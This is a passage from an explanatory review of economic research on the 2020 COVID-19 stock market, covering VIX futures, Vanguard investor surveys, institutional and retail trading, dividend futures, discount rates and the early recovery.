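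Cheng mentions another explanation that involves no error. If investors expected the government to rescue the economy when volatility became extreme, a high VIX might have come with good news for shareholders. In the earlier example, suppose a dollar is worth only half as much to investors when the VIX is 40 as when it is 20, because stocks have just risen sharply on news of a rescue. The fair price of the future would be (0.5 × 40 + 1 × 20)/1.5, or about 27, which is below the expected value of 30.

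The daily prices in Cheng's draft don't fit this explanation well. On each of the 15 trading days from 24 February to 13 March, the March future moved in the opposite direction to the S&P 500. It was therefore still good insurance against a fall in stocks, and shareholders should have been willing to pay extra for it. Expectations of a rescue may have mattered more later in March, when the government and the Federal Reserve were announcing large measures. Cheng concludes that his results do not distinguish between mispricing and rational pricing under some model economists have not yet developed.

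### Investors who are slow to change their beliefs about volatility

In *Volatility Expectations and Returns*, Lochstoer and Muir (2020) attribute the pattern to two errors. Some investors don't update their expectations every month, so the average expectation lags behind events. Those who do update overestimate how long changes in volatility last. Together, these errors make investors underreact at first and overreact later.

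In the model, investors' expectation of next month's variance (the square of volatility) depends on a weighted average of past months' variance. Each month's weight is a fraction φ (phi) of the following month's weight. With φ = 0.5, the latest month gets half the total weight, the month before it a quarter, and so on. The latest month's variance alone is enough for a correct forecast in this model.

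Suppose variance jumps 100 units above normal. With the parameters Lochstoer and Muir chose to fit the data, 71 of these units should remain a month later, but investors expect only 40. One month after the shock, the correct forecast for the next month is 50 units above normal, and investors expect 48. After two months, the figures are 36 and 44. Insurance against volatility is therefore too cheap right after the shock and too expensive a few months later. The VIX premium followed the same sequence in 2020, turning negative in late February and positive in mid-April.

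Lochstoer and Muir found direct evidence of slow beliefs in a quarterly survey of company finance chiefs from 2001 to 2018. Respondents gave a high and a low estimate of the stock market's return over the next year, and the gap between the two shows how much volatility they expected. Their answers implied a φ of 0.87, whereas the best forecast would have given almost no weight to earlier months. The same calculation with the VIX gave 0.42, so market prices were also slow to adjust, but much less so than the finance chiefs' expectations.

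They tested whether a reward for risk could explain the pattern instead by examining options on the shares of 6,489 American companies from 1996 to 2017. After a company's share price became more volatile, its options tended to be too cheap relative to the volatility that followed. This was true even after removing changes that affected all companies in the same month. Investors can avoid the risks of a single company by owning many, so they should not demand much reward for bearing them. Risk alone is therefore a hard way to explain the low option prices.

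They also considered whether investors might have been learning sensibly about a new situation. They argue that in 2008 investors feared a long crisis and then found that volatility fell quickly. Such learning would have made insurance too expensive at the start, but its price was too low.

Their account requires investors to make modest mistakes. In the model, investors' expectations have a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct forecast. Anyone who noticed the errors could profit from them, but not easily. The professional traders who correct such prices usually earn their living by selling volatility, so when it jumps, they have just lost money and can least afford to buy. The model leaves these traders out because it treats all investors as one person. It also uses monthly periods, while the largest gaps in Cheng's data opened within days.

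### High volatility without investor error

Berrada, Detemple and Rindisbacher (2025), in *Volatility During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, explain the extreme volatility of 2020 with a model in which investors make no systematic mistakes. It combines a stock market model with an epidemic model that divides the population into susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered and dead. Investors do not know whether the economy is in a normal period, a recession or a boom. They update their probabilities by Bayes' rule as they see data on consumption, dividends and unemployment, and they become more risk-averse when they think a recession is more likely.

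In this model, illness and lockdowns reduce the number of people who can work. The resulting rise in unemployment is much larger if the economy was in a boom than if it was in a recession. Investors can therefore learn more about the state of the economy from unemployment figures during a pandemic than they normally can, and stock prices react more strongly to those figures. Berrada and colleagues attribute the whole spike in volatility during the first wave to this effect. The model fits poorly if investors' risk aversion is constant or if the epidemic is left out.

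Large price swings in March are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of panic or error. But Berrada and colleagues chose their model's 26 parameters to fit case counts and actual volatility from 1 January to 7 August 2020, and many of these data were not available in February. They did test the model on later data by forecasting volatility five days ahead, and it did better than the closest alternative in all but the first of six periods. The University of Geneva acknowledges in its summary of the paper that the model also leaves out monetary policy, although central banks did much to calm markets that spring.

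Berrada and colleagues did not use futures prices, so their model does not explain why VIX futures were priced below forecasts of the VIX. They write in their introduction that markets "initially failed to react" to clear early evidence from China because investors discounted the possibility that the virus would spread to other continents.

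## What individual investors believed and how they traded, February to April 2020

Prices alone cannot show whether stocks stayed high in February 2020 because investors thought the virus was harmless or because worried investors did not act. Vanguard, an American fund company that manages about $6 trillion, was surveying its clients about the stock market at the time. *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2020) compared the clients' answers with what they did in their accounts.

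### The Vanguard surveys

*A Unique Look at Investors' Surprising Reactions to the COVID Crash* (Walsh, 2021) describes a survey of Vanguard clients that researchers had run every two months since February 2017. They drew the sample from about 10 million American individual investors and members of workplace retirement plans. Clients answered on 11 and 12 February, a week before the record close; on 11 and 12 March, after stocks had fallen more than 20%; and on 16 and 17 April, when the market had risen 25% from its low.

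The questionnaire took less than ten minutes. It asked what return clients expected from stocks over the next year and the next ten years, how fast they expected the economy to grow, and how likely they thought a disaster was. A stock market disaster meant a loss of more than 30% over the next year. An economic disaster meant that output would shrink by more than 3% a year for three years. None of these questions was about the virus.

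The table combines averages from the study with figures that the magazine Institutional Investor reported from it.

| | February | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Expected stock return, next year | 6.4% | 1.3% (March) |
| Expected stock return, next ten years (per year) | 6.9% | 7.2% (April) |
| Expected economic growth, next ten years (per year) | 3.1% | 3.5% (April) |
| Probability of a stock market disaster | 4.5% | 8% (April) |
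| Probability of an economic disaster | 5% | 8.5% (April) |
| Disagreement about next year's return (standard deviation) | 5.3 points | 10.1 points (March) |

In February, fewer than one client in ten expected a return below 2%. Clients could have expected an ordinary return because they were complacent or because they thought stock prices already allowed for the virus. The low probability they gave to a disaster is also ambiguous, because the question was about the loss after a full year. Stocks were higher in February 2021 than in February 2020, so a client who foresaw both the crash and the recovery would have put this probability near zero.

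Clients' disagreement about returns almost doubled by March, mainly because some became very pessimistic. The most pessimistic tenth had expected returns of 2% or less in February and expected losses of at least 10% in March, while the most optimistic tenth lowered their expectations only from 12% to 10%. Clients disagreed about as much in April, although stocks had recovered part of their losses.

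The steady ten-year forecasts are less optimistic than they seem. In mid-April the S&P 500 was about 17% lower than at the time of the February survey. If it grew 7.2% a year from that lower level, in 2030 it would be about 15% below where growth of 6.9% a year from the February level would have taken it. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that clients expected most of the loss to be permanent. But clients may have given the same customary figure of about 7% without considering where prices stood.

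### Optimists sold the most, but not much

Giglio and colleagues divided the February respondents into three equal groups by the return they expected over the next year, then followed their accounts through February and March. To separate trading from the effect of falling prices, they valued each client's holdings at 31 January prices.

| | Optimists | Neutrals | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected return in February | 12.2% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
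| Share of portfolio in stocks, 31 January | 73% | 66% | 62% |
| Reduction in that share through trading | 1.05 points | 0.98 points | 0.63 points |
| Reduction relative to stocks owned | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Clients who left their portfolio nearly unchanged | 67% | 73% | 70% |

The optimists reduced the share of their portfolio in stocks the most, and they had also lowered their expectations the most. Among clients who had expected a return above 10% in February, 87% expected less in March. But the optimists also owned more stocks to begin with, and the neutrals sold slightly more relative to what they owned. The clearest result is that about 70% of clients in every group hardly traded. Even the optimists who did trade only reduced their share in stocks from 68% to 64%.

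These trades are tiny compared with the change in beliefs. In the simplest textbook model, an investor chooses:

share in stocks = (expected return − safe interest rate) / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

The average client's expected return on stocks, minus the safe interest rate (1.44% in February and 0.39% in March), fell from 4.9% to 0.9%. If risk aversion and variance were unchanged, clients should have cut their stock holdings in the same proportion, from 70% of a portfolio to 13%, for example. The same rule implies that the optimists should have held about 16 times as much stock as the pessimists before the crash. Maggiori told Walsh that the link between beliefs and trades was about ten times weaker than the researchers' benchmark models predict.

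Giglio suggested to Institutional Investor that clients may have done nothing because they were not paying attention, wanted to avoid tax on their gains, or found it too much effort to work out what to do. Those saving for retirement also had a good reason not to act, since their ten-year expectations had not worsened.

Trades this small could not have caused much of the crash. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimates that investing an extra dollar in stocks raises the value of the whole market by about $5, a much larger effect than standard theory predicts. At that rate, if investors who owned half of the market had each sold 1.4% of their stocks, they would have sold 0.7% of the market and lowered prices by about 3.5%.

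Stock prices reflect investors' beliefs only to the extent that investors trade on them, and most Vanguard clients hardly did.

### The early pessimists

Some clients surveyed in February already expected stocks to lose money over the next year. In March, 44% of them raised their forecast by more than five percentage points, while most other clients lowered theirs. Maggiori thinks these early pessimists had presumably seen the virus spreading abroad, and some considered stocks cheap enough after the crash.

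This interpretation is uncertain, partly because the group was small. The published percentages suggest that only about 32 of its members answered again in March, and about 49 in April. Some of the change would also have happened without any news, because people who give an unusually low answer in one survey, perhaps by mistake, tend to give a more typical one in the next.

Some of the pessimists may also have been gloomy for years. Persistent differences between individuals explain 51% of the variation in survey answers since 2017, while differences between survey dates explain only 6%, even with the crash included. If the early pessimists had also expected losses in 2018 and 2019, their February answers would show little foresight about the virus.

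The most pessimistic third of clients still had 62% of their money in stocks at the end of January and sold little in February and March.

### New evidence, old evidence or falling prices

Clients who lowered their forecasts between February and March may have been responding to new evidence, such as the outbreak in Italy. They may also have been late to recognise what the January case counts implied, or have become more pessimistic because prices had fallen. All these influences changed in the month between the surveys, so the results can't separate them. The second survey was also open on 12 March, when the S&P 500 fell 9.5%, so some clients answered before that fall and others after it.

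In the daily account data, optimists sold between the end of February and early March, so they did not sell on the evidence available in January. They bought back some of their stocks by the end of March, after prices had started to rise. Selling after a fall and buying after a rise suggests that they were following prices. But they may also have been responding to the news, which was bad when they sold and better when they bought, because by then the government and the Federal Reserve had announced large rescue measures.

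Clients' views of the economy explain little of the change in their stock forecasts. The correlation between changes in expected one-year returns and changes in expected three-year economic growth was only 0.16. It should have been higher if economic evidence had driven both, although careless answers would also reduce it. Prices can influence professionals' forecasts too. *Do Institutional Investors Stabilize Equity Markets in Crisis Periods* (Glossner, Matos and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Chaudhry, which found that stock analysts raise their profit forecasts after price increases that have nothing to do with profits.

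To separate the explanations, the researchers would have had to ask clients in early February how likely a pandemic was and how far stocks would fall if one came. A client who put the chance at 5% and the fall at 30% would have underrated the evidence about the disease, while one who put them at 80% and 3% would have underrated the damage. Both would have given similar answers to the questions Vanguard asked.

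### Comparison with models of disagreement

The survey supports the assumption that investors have different and lasting prior beliefs. It gives less support to how Ottaviani and Sørensen derive a price lag from those beliefs. In their model, traders keep their order from most to least optimistic when new evidence arrives. Among Vanguard clients, some of the most optimistic and most pessimistic changed places. This does not directly contradict the model, because a forecast of returns depends on the price as well as on the pandemic. A pessimist who thought an index of 3,380 was too high could consider 2,500 cheap without changing his mind about the virus.

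Giglio and colleagues see a closer match with models in which former optimists sell to people who have become more hopeful than they are. Miller's account of markets without short selling also predicts that owners who lose confidence will sell.

The crash shifted little influence over prices from optimists to pessimists, because it reduced their wealth by similar proportions. When stocks fall 34%, an investor with 73% of her wealth in stocks loses 25% of it, and one with 62% in stocks loses 21%.

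The survey also conflicts with theories in which a crash raises the reward investors expect for bearing risk. Vanguard clients saw a greater risk of disaster in March, but they expected a smaller reward. Either they were mistaken about future returns, or the investors who set prices had different expectations.

### Which institutions sold

Glossner and colleagues studied the holdings of institutional investors such as mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds. These institutions owned 81% of the average company's shares at the end of 2019. Their ownership fell by 0.7 percentage points in the first quarter of 2020, whereas their purchases and sales had roughly balanced in each quarter of 2019.

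The tenth of institutions that cut their stock holdings the most, by at least 15.7% after allowing for price changes, lowered institutional ownership by 1.1 percentage points. The others raised it by 0.4 points. Mutual fund managers and investment advisers made up 47% of the heavy sellers, and hedge funds 28%. These sellers showed little regard for how much debt or cash a company had, presumably because they wanted less risk or their clients were withdrawing money. The other institutions moved money into companies with little debt and plenty of cash.

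Hedge funds would be natural candidates for the informed traders who wait in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. A 2020 draft of the study estimated that hedge funds sold about $100 billion of stocks in the first quarter, or 4.4% of their assets, according to Institutional Investor's *As Robinhood Investors Pounced Hedge Funds Bailed*. The final version finds that other institutions' selling also lowered prices.

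Institutions report their holdings only at the end of each quarter, so these data cannot show whether they sold in early February or in late March. The shares of companies with more institutional owners did no worse than others in the early phase of the outbreak. Much of their underperformance came after 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. This timing is a hint that institutions did not foresee the crash.

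Glossner and colleagues attribute about 4 percentage points of a 31% fall in share prices to the heavy sellers. The figure is rough because it applies differences between companies to the whole market, but it is close to the 3.5% fall that Gabaix and Koijen's estimate implies for net sales of 0.7% of the market. Most of the fall therefore did not require one group of investors to sell large amounts to another. If buyers and sellers both think a share is worth less, its price can drop with hardly any trading.

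### Small investors as buyers

Individual investors bought many of the shares that institutions sold. Glossner and colleagues found that individuals bought more of a company's shares when institutions were selling them, although the correlation was modest (−0.20).

Vanguard's own figures also show more buyers than sellers. About 8% of Vanguard's client households traded between 19 February and 20 March, and seven in ten of those moved money into stocks, according to ThinkAdvisor's *More Individual Investors Jumping Into Stock Market* (2020). Yet the survey respondents sold stocks on average. Older and wealthier clients were more likely to sell, so a minority of households could have accounted for most of the money traded. The respondents were also unusually active, as about 30% of them changed the share they held in stocks by at least one percentage point in two months.

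Vanguard's *Cash panickers* (2020) found that fewer than 0.5% of clients sold all their stocks and stayed in cash between 19 February and 31 May. At the end of March, more than half of those who did were better off than if they had done nothing, but by the end of May about 85% were worse off.

Users of Robinhood, a trading app popular with young beginners, also increased their holdings. Welch (2020), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, counted how many accounts held each stock. The total normally grew 0.22% per trading day, but about 3% at its fastest in late March. Purchases rose the day after a large market move and again four or five days later. A bank transfer takes about that long, which suggests that users were adding new money.

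Welch calls these users a small stabilising force. The 13 million users had an average of $2,000 in their accounts, for a total of about $26 billion, or roughly 0.1% of the value of the S&P 500. They also bought after large price rises, and the market's fall explains only a small part of the growth in their holdings. The data are counts of accounts rather than dollar amounts, and each new customer received a free share.

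Very rich investors bought too. *Asset Demand of U.S. Households* (Gabaix, Koijen and colleagues, 2024) used records from a platform for financial advisers, including 439 portfolios worth more than $1 billion at some point. In downturns, the richest households bought American stocks and less wealthy ones sold. Even during the pandemic, these flows were small and partly cancelled each other out. The results don't necessarily conflict with Vanguard's, since a client whom Vanguard considers wealthy may be among the less wealthy on this platform.

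Stock exchanges in several other countries record trades by type of investor. *COVID caused a negative bubble* (Ülkü, Ali and colleagues, 2023) found that individuals were net buyers during the crash in South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey, Japan, Russia and Pakistan. Foreign institutions sold, and kept selling as prices recovered. In American stock index futures, asset managers sold heavily in March, while dealers bought near the low and gained about $30 billion by November. Hedge funds bought small amounts during the crash, which does not fit the idea that informed traders rushed to sell.

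On 30 March, Axios' *Investment professionals are selling while mom and pop buy the coronavirus dip* (2020) warned that buying by small investors was normally a sign to sell. This time small investors did well in most of the countries Ülkü and colleagues studied. In South Korea, individuals' trades had earned them about $8.9 billion by November, while foreign investors had lost $8.5 billion. Ülkü and colleagues attribute much of this success to luck. Individuals often buy after prices fall, and lockdowns and government payments gave many of them time and money to buy more just as the market recovered.

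Individuals also caused some of the institutional selling. Clients withdrew large sums from stock funds in March, which forced fund managers to sell while other individuals were buying shares directly. Fund clients returned only after prices had fully recovered.

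## The March 2020 low: expected dividends, fear of risk and forced selling

The S&P 500 closed at 2,237 on 23 March 2020, 34% below its February record. Investors may have paid so little for shares because they expected years of low dividends, or because they demanded a higher return for bearing risk. Some may have sold because they needed cash, and the part of the fall caused by their sales would not have reflected a forecast. Economists cannot separate these causes using the index alone, so they have also studied the prices of claims to a single year's dividends, records of how many people were going to work, and analysts' profit forecasts.

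### How many years of dividends a fall of a third represents

Suppose that each year's dividend is worth a fixed percentage less today than the dividend of the year before. If the first ten years make up a fifth of the stock market's value, as Gormsen and Koijen estimate, that percentage must be about 2.2%, and the first n years make up this share of the index:

share = 1 − 0.978ⁿ

If companies paid no dividends for three years and then returned to their old path, the index should fall 6.5%. Five years without dividends should lower it by 10.5%. Lost dividends would justify a fall of 34% only if companies paid nothing for about 19 years. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 each lasted two years or less.

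Partial losses would explain even less of the fall. If the value of each of the first ten dividends fell by 40%, the index would lose only 8%, so most of the fall must have come from a drop in the value of dividends more than ten years away.

That value is very sensitive to the discount rate. When dividends grow at a steady rate, the index is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. In this example the gap is about 2.3 percentage points. If it widens to 3.5 points, the index loses 34%. Investors who required an extra 1.2 percentage points of return every year from then on would have paid no more than the March price, even if they expected the virus to have no effect on dividends.

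### Prices for single years of dividends

The buyer of a dividend future agrees today on a price to pay later for all the dividends of an index in one given year. Contracts on the S&P 500 trade in Chicago, and contracts on the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area, trade on the Eurex exchange. Because the buyer pays only at the end, the safe interest rate drops out of the calculation:

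futures price = expected dividend / (1 + reward for risk)

The reward for risk is the total extra return that investors require over the life of the contract. Suppose that in January they expect a dividend of $66 in two years and require a reward of 10%, so a futures contract on that dividend costs $60. By March its price has fallen 30%, to $42. If the required reward is still 10%, investors now expect a dividend of 42 × 1.10 = $46.20, also 30% less than in January. If fear has raised the reward to 25%, they expect 42 × 1.25 = $52.50, only about 20% less.

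Gormsen and Koijen use this relation to calculate a lower bound on the change in expected dividends since January. If the required reward has not fallen over that time, expected dividends cannot have fallen by a larger percentage than the futures price. The bound requires no historical data and holds for each year separately. It applies to the change in expectations, not to dividend growth itself. For example, if investors had expected dividends to rise 12% over two years and then lowered their forecast of the level of dividends by 18%, they would now expect a fall of about 8%.

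Their second measure is a forecast, and it does rely on history. For each index they calculated an equity yield from the latest yearly dividend and the price of the two-year future:

equity yield = ½ × ln(latest dividend / futures price)

The yield is high when investors will pay little for future dividends. Gormsen and Koijen used data from 2006 to 2017 for the United States, Europe and Japan to estimate how dividend growth over the following year varied with the yield. The yield explained 58% of the variation in growth. In their June 2020 draft, growth was 0.95 percentage points lower for each extra point of yield. A 30% fall in the two-year future raises the yield by about 18 points and so lowers the forecast for next year's dividends by about 17%.

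They then convert the dividend forecast into a forecast of gross domestic product (GDP), the output of the whole economy. They multiply the dividend forecast by 0.22 because dividends moved more than four times as much as GDP in past American downturns.

### Estimates from March to July

The table shows estimates from the August 2020 version, all as changes since 1 January. The dividend forecasts for the end of March are the GDP forecasts divided by 0.22.

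| Measure | Date | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on expected dividends (two-year futures) | 20 March | over 30% lower | over 40% lower |
| | 20 July | 17% lower | 28% lower |
| Forecast of dividends over the next year | End of March | about 27% lower | about 36% lower |
| | 20 July | 8% lower | 14% lower |
| Forecast of GDP growth over the next year | End of March | nearly 6 points lower | nearly 8 points lower |
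| | 20 July | 2 points lower | 3 points lower |

These expectations fell later than stock prices. On 11 March, when the S&P 500 was already 19% below its record, the forecast for American dividends had fallen by less than 5%. Dividend futures reached their low at the end of March, about a week after stocks did. Between 20 and 26 March, news of government and central bank support raised stock prices by about 10%, but futures on the next few years' dividends fell slightly. Investors apparently thought the support would protect companies in the long run but would not restore dividends soon.

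A low futures price could reflect restrictions on dividends rather than low expected profits. In late March there were rumours that Congress would forbid companies that took government aid to pay dividends until September. To keep money in the financial system, regulators could also stop banks and insurers from paying dividends. A healthy bank that obeyed such an order would lower the futures price as much as a failing one, so the forecasts may exaggerate the expected damage to the economy.

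The record of the 2008 financial crisis supports the method. In November 2008, futures prices implied that investors had lowered their expectations for S&P 500 dividends two years ahead by up to 25%. Dividends turned out about 30% below their earlier trend. *Implied dividend volatility and expected growth* (Gormsen, Koijen and Martin, 2021) tested the method on the pandemic, using the prices of options on dividends to estimate the reward for risk. That reward changed considerably over time, but changes in expected growth accounted for most of the movement in dividend futures.

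Forecasting GDP from dividends is less reliable. In an early version of the estimates published by Chicago Booth, the forecast for American dividends was down 28% as of 18 March, but the forecast for GDP was down only 2.6%. With the later multiplier, the same dividend forecast would have lowered the GDP forecast by about 6%.

### Why distant dividends lost value

Between 19 February and 5 March the S&P 500 fell by more than 10%, while futures on the next year's dividends lost only a few percent. Nearly all of this loss was therefore in the value of distant dividends. Gormsen and Koijen find it implausible that investors expected a pandemic to harm dividends ten years away more than those of 2021, and conclude that the discount rate must have risen. From 5 to 12 March, near and distant dividends both lost value sharply.

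The argument is convincing for a short pandemic, but the first futures prices may have understated the near-term risk. Companies dislike cutting dividends and often keep paying them for a while after profits fall. In early March, investors could have expected a bad year for profits and still counted on most of the next dividend.

Investors may also have feared permanent damage. Gormsen and Koijen's June draft includes a model in which the pandemic may end in a financial crisis because too many companies and households cannot repay their debts. Dividends return to normal unless the crisis happens, in which case the value of future dividends is permanently lower. In the model, the two-year dividend future shows how much social distancing costs companies, and the rest of the fall in stocks, after an adjustment for bond yields, shows how much investors fear a crisis.

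By this measure, the fear of a crisis began to rise in mid-February, when near-term dividends had barely moved. At its peak, the probability of a crisis was 55% higher than on 20 February, for example 15.5% instead of 10%. It then declined, but on 8 June it was still 10% above the February level. These estimates depend on the model, which does not specify whether a crisis would lower dividends or make investors more averse to risk.

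By 20 July, when the S&P 500 stood at 3,251, dividends more than ten years away had regained almost all their value. The index was still 135 points below its record, and the first ten years of dividends accounted for 112 of those points. So in March investors had either demanded an unusually high return or feared a lasting loss that they no longer expected in July.

### Stocks fell before people stopped going to work

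In *Stock Prices and Economic Activity in the Time of Coronavirus*, Davis, Liu and Sheng (2021) compared share prices in 34 countries with Google's data on visits to workplaces, a rough daily measure of economic activity. Shares fell 30% between 17 February and 12 March, before visits declined. Over the next 11 days, shares lost another 10 percentage points and visits dropped by 40%. By 9 April shares had recovered half their losses, although even fewer people were going to work.

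Investors were also ahead of professional economists. On 12 March, when the S&P 500 was 27% below its record, the consensus forecast was for the American economy to grow at a yearly rate of 1.8% in the second quarter, according to Ross and Ross. A month later, economists forecast a fall of 22% for that quarter and had raised their third-quarter forecast to growth of 9.8%.

This is good evidence that stock prices contained a forecast of the recession, though only a few weeks ahead. Investors elsewhere could already see what a lockdown had done in China. Davis and colleagues found no such lead in China itself, where movement within cities fell by about 60% between 15 January and 3 February while shares lost nearly 20%.

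Predicting which countries would suffer most is a harder test of investors' foresight. Davis and colleagues compared each country's share prices with its workplace visits the next day, from 12 to 23 March, after removing the average movement of all countries on each day. Where shares were 10 percentage points lower, visits were 3.7 points lower the next day. This relation disappears when they also remove lasting differences between countries, but they give that result little weight because they had at most eight days of data for each country.

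They also related daily changes in visits to changes in share prices over the previous six trading days, and again found that falling prices came before falling activity. They state that a 1% fall in share prices on each of the six days predicts a drop of 6.4 points in visits. But their coefficients add up to 1.07, which implies a drop of about 1.1 points, so the larger figure seems to count the six days twice.

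Even if stock prices moved before the economy did, they could still have lagged the medical evidence. Davis and colleagues quote the economist Robert Shiller, who wondered, as Vasileiou did, why stocks rose after the WHO's emergency declaration. They answer that the WHO had made five such declarations since 2009 and none had led to a crash. They think it was reasonable for investors in early and even mid-February to expect only modest economic damage, but they do not rule out that the market reacted too slowly.

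### A crash four times too large for the model

Davis and colleagues then asked whether the expected recession was bad enough to justify the crash. They used a model by the economist Robert Barro in which rare disasters, such as wars and depressions, strike the economy. The model assumes that shareholders receive everything the economy produces and that output follows a random walk, so a loss is permanent and has no effect on later growth.

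After a disaster, investors in this model face the same growth prospects and the same risks as before, only with lower output. They therefore pay the same multiple of output for shares. Apart from tiny effects of normal growth and ordinary shocks over a few weeks, this gives:

change in ln(share price) = change in ln(output)

Global shares fell about 40%, or 51 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm), between 17 February and 23 March. Davis and colleagues extended the 2014–2019 trend in American GDP per person and measured how far actual GDP fell below it. The largest gap, in the second quarter of 2020, was 11.6 log points, or about 11%. They treat this as the largest loss of output that investors could have expected, since most people expected output to recover quickly. The crash was therefore more than four times as large as the model implies, and perhaps ten times.

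Adding fear of another disaster does not help the model explain the low prices. In this version of the model, people who think a disaster is more likely want to save more, and their saving pushes share prices up. Other economists have changed the model's assumptions about preferences so that such fear lowers prices. The calculation therefore faces the joint-hypothesis problem, because it shows that investors overreacted only if this model describes how they should value shares.

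Company debt would make the predicted fall somewhat larger. If a company has financed 30% of its assets with debt and those assets lose 11% of their value, its shareholders lose about 16%. Davis and colleagues doubt that this effect is large enough to explain the gap between the predicted and actual falls.

The assumption that dividends move one-for-one with output matters more. If dividends fall more than four times as much as GDP, as Gormsen and Koijen estimate, an output loss of 11.6 log points would cut them by about 41%. A permanent cut of that size would justify the whole crash, but if dividends recovered after three years, the index should lose less than 3%. Whether expected dividends justify the crash therefore depends on how long investors expected the cut to last.

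### Analysts' forecasts and the discount rate

Landier and Thesmar (2020), in *Earnings Expectations during the COVID-19 Crisis*, studied stock analysts' profit forecasts for individual companies several years ahead. By mid-May 2020, analysts had gradually lowered their forecasts of that year's profits by 16%, but they had changed their forecasts for later years much less.

The May 2020 draft, *Earnings Expectations in the COVID Crisis*, explains how to calculate a discount rate from such forecasts. Landier and Thesmar began with the 1,000 largest American listed companies. For each one they looked for the rate *r* at which the forecast profits are worth exactly the current share price:

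price = E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + E₃/(1 + r)³ + value of later profits

E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the forecast profits per share for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Later profits grow at a constant rate, taken from the past sales growth of the company's industry. When the share price falls further than the forecasts, the calculated discount rate rises.

In the published version, the average discount rate rose from 8.5% in mid-February to 11% at the end of March, then returned to 8.5% by mid-May. If profits grow 3.5% a year, that rise alone lowers a share's value by a third. Landier and Thesmar conclude that lower profit forecasts explain the entire decline in share values between January and mid-May. The much deeper fall in March and the later rebound came mostly from changes in the discount rate.

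The March estimate of the discount rate is too high if investors had already lowered their profit expectations and analysts had not yet caught up. This happened in September 2008, when, according to the May draft, analysts' forecasts for 2009 and 2010 were about 60% higher than the profits companies went on to earn. If investors in late March 2020 already expected profits to be permanently 16% lower, a share that had lost a third of its value would imply a discount rate of about 9.8%. The lag in analysts' forecasts would then account for roughly half of the apparent rise in the rate. The 16% figure is a generous allowance for that lag, because even in May analysts did not expect such a large loss to be permanent.

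The discount rate can also rise without any change in investors' attitude to risk. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 and safe debts of $30. If investors want an extra 4% a year for bearing the risk of the assets, shareholders must earn an extra $4 on their $70, or 5.7%. If the assets fall to $80 and the debt stays at $30, shareholders need an extra $3.20 on $50, or 6.4%. In the May draft, this effect added about two percentage points to the discount rate at the end of March. The total rate in the draft was 10% in February and 13% in March. These figures are higher than the published ones, so the rise is better established than the level.

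*Stock markets during COVID-19* (2022), a review of the research, also names expected growth and the discount rate as main causes of the price movements. The Vanguard survey fits less well with a higher discount rate, because its respondents expected lower returns after the crash.

### Selling government bonds to raise cash

Until early March, frightened investors bought US Treasury bonds, as they usually do in a crisis. The government is almost certain to repay them, and they had become more valuable as interest rates fell. But between 9 and 18 March, the yield on ten-year Treasuries rose from about 0.5% to 1.2%, which means their price fell by about 6%, even as the S&P 500 lost another 13%.

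Investors sold their safest assets along with their riskiest ones because they needed cash. Mutual funds had to pay clients who were withdrawing money. Some hedge funds had bought Treasuries with borrowed money and had to sell when lenders demanded larger deposits. Foreign central banks wanted dollars. Treasuries are normally the easiest asset to turn into cash, so many investors sold them at once, and dealers could not absorb the volume.

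Bond yields can also rise because investors forecast heavy government borrowing, but the quick reversal of this rise fits a shortage of buyers much better. By 23 March the ten-year yield had fallen back below 0.8%, and the Federal Reserve had begun to buy Treasuries on a very large scale. If fear of government borrowing had caused the rise, yields should have stayed high, because Congress was about to approve some $2 trillion of spending. The stress also distorted economists' measurements. Bond yields swung so widely that Gormsen and Koijen had to average their crisis probabilities over seven days.

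Funds that had to raise cash presumably sold shares as well as Treasuries, but the disorder in the Treasury market can't be used to measure how much this contributed to the fall in stocks. Glossner and colleagues' estimate for the heaviest institutional sellers, about 4 percentage points of a 31% fall, gives a rough idea of the scale. It is only rough because it includes some institutions that sold by choice and leaves out other investors who needed cash.

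Forced sales may also have affected dividend futures. Gormsen and Koijen point out that trading in Euro Stoxx 50 dividend futures peaked at 100,000 contracts a day, compared with an average of 20,000 in 2019. The gap between buying and selling prices for 2021 dividends averaged only 0.27% around midday between January and mid-May, so traders could still deal cheaply. But one would also expect heavy trading if some traders were forced to sell.

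## The recovery from 23 March to the vaccine news of November 2020

The US stock market started to recover while the pandemic was still getting worse. The S&P 500 rose 29% between 23 March and 17 April, returning to its August 2019 level. Cox, Greenwald and Ludvigson (2020), in *What Explains the COVID-19 Stock Market?*, point out that unemployment was 3.7% in August 2019 and 14.7% in April 2020. Because the rise began from a low level, it recovered only about 56% of the points lost since February. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the US market had regained 73% of its lost value by the end of May and 95% by 22 July, although the country had failed to control the virus.

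Alfaro and colleagues note that stocks can rise during an epidemic if it turns out less severe than investors had feared. But by July the American epidemic had not clearly gone better than people expected in March, so the recovery needs another explanation as well.

Prices may have recovered because panic or forced selling had pushed them too low in March. Governments and central banks may also have improved the outlook for companies. A third possibility is that the discount rate fell, because safe interest rates fell or because investors demanded a smaller risk premium. These explanations overlap. For example, a central bank can lower the discount rate, and a risk premium that jumps and then drops within weeks looks much like a panic.

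### Profits, interest rates and fear

Cox and colleagues used a model estimated on data on American companies since 1952. In the model, the value of the stock market depends on the economy's output, the share of output that companies keep as profit, the short-term interest rate and the price of risk, which is the reward investors demand for bearing a given amount of risk.

The output figures come from a May 2020 survey of professional forecasters. The median forecast was that output would fall 9.7% in the second quarter, then grow fast enough to close about a quarter of the remaining gap every three months. The shortfalls in later quarters add up to about 28% of one quarter's output. If dividends fall in step with output and a quarter's dividends are about 0.55% of the index's value, the index should lose only 0.15%. Even a permanent 9.7% loss of output would explain less than a quarter of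 the crash.

Lower profit margins do little to explain the crash. To account for all of it, the temporary part of companies' share of output would have had to fall more than six times as far as it ever had since the Second World War.

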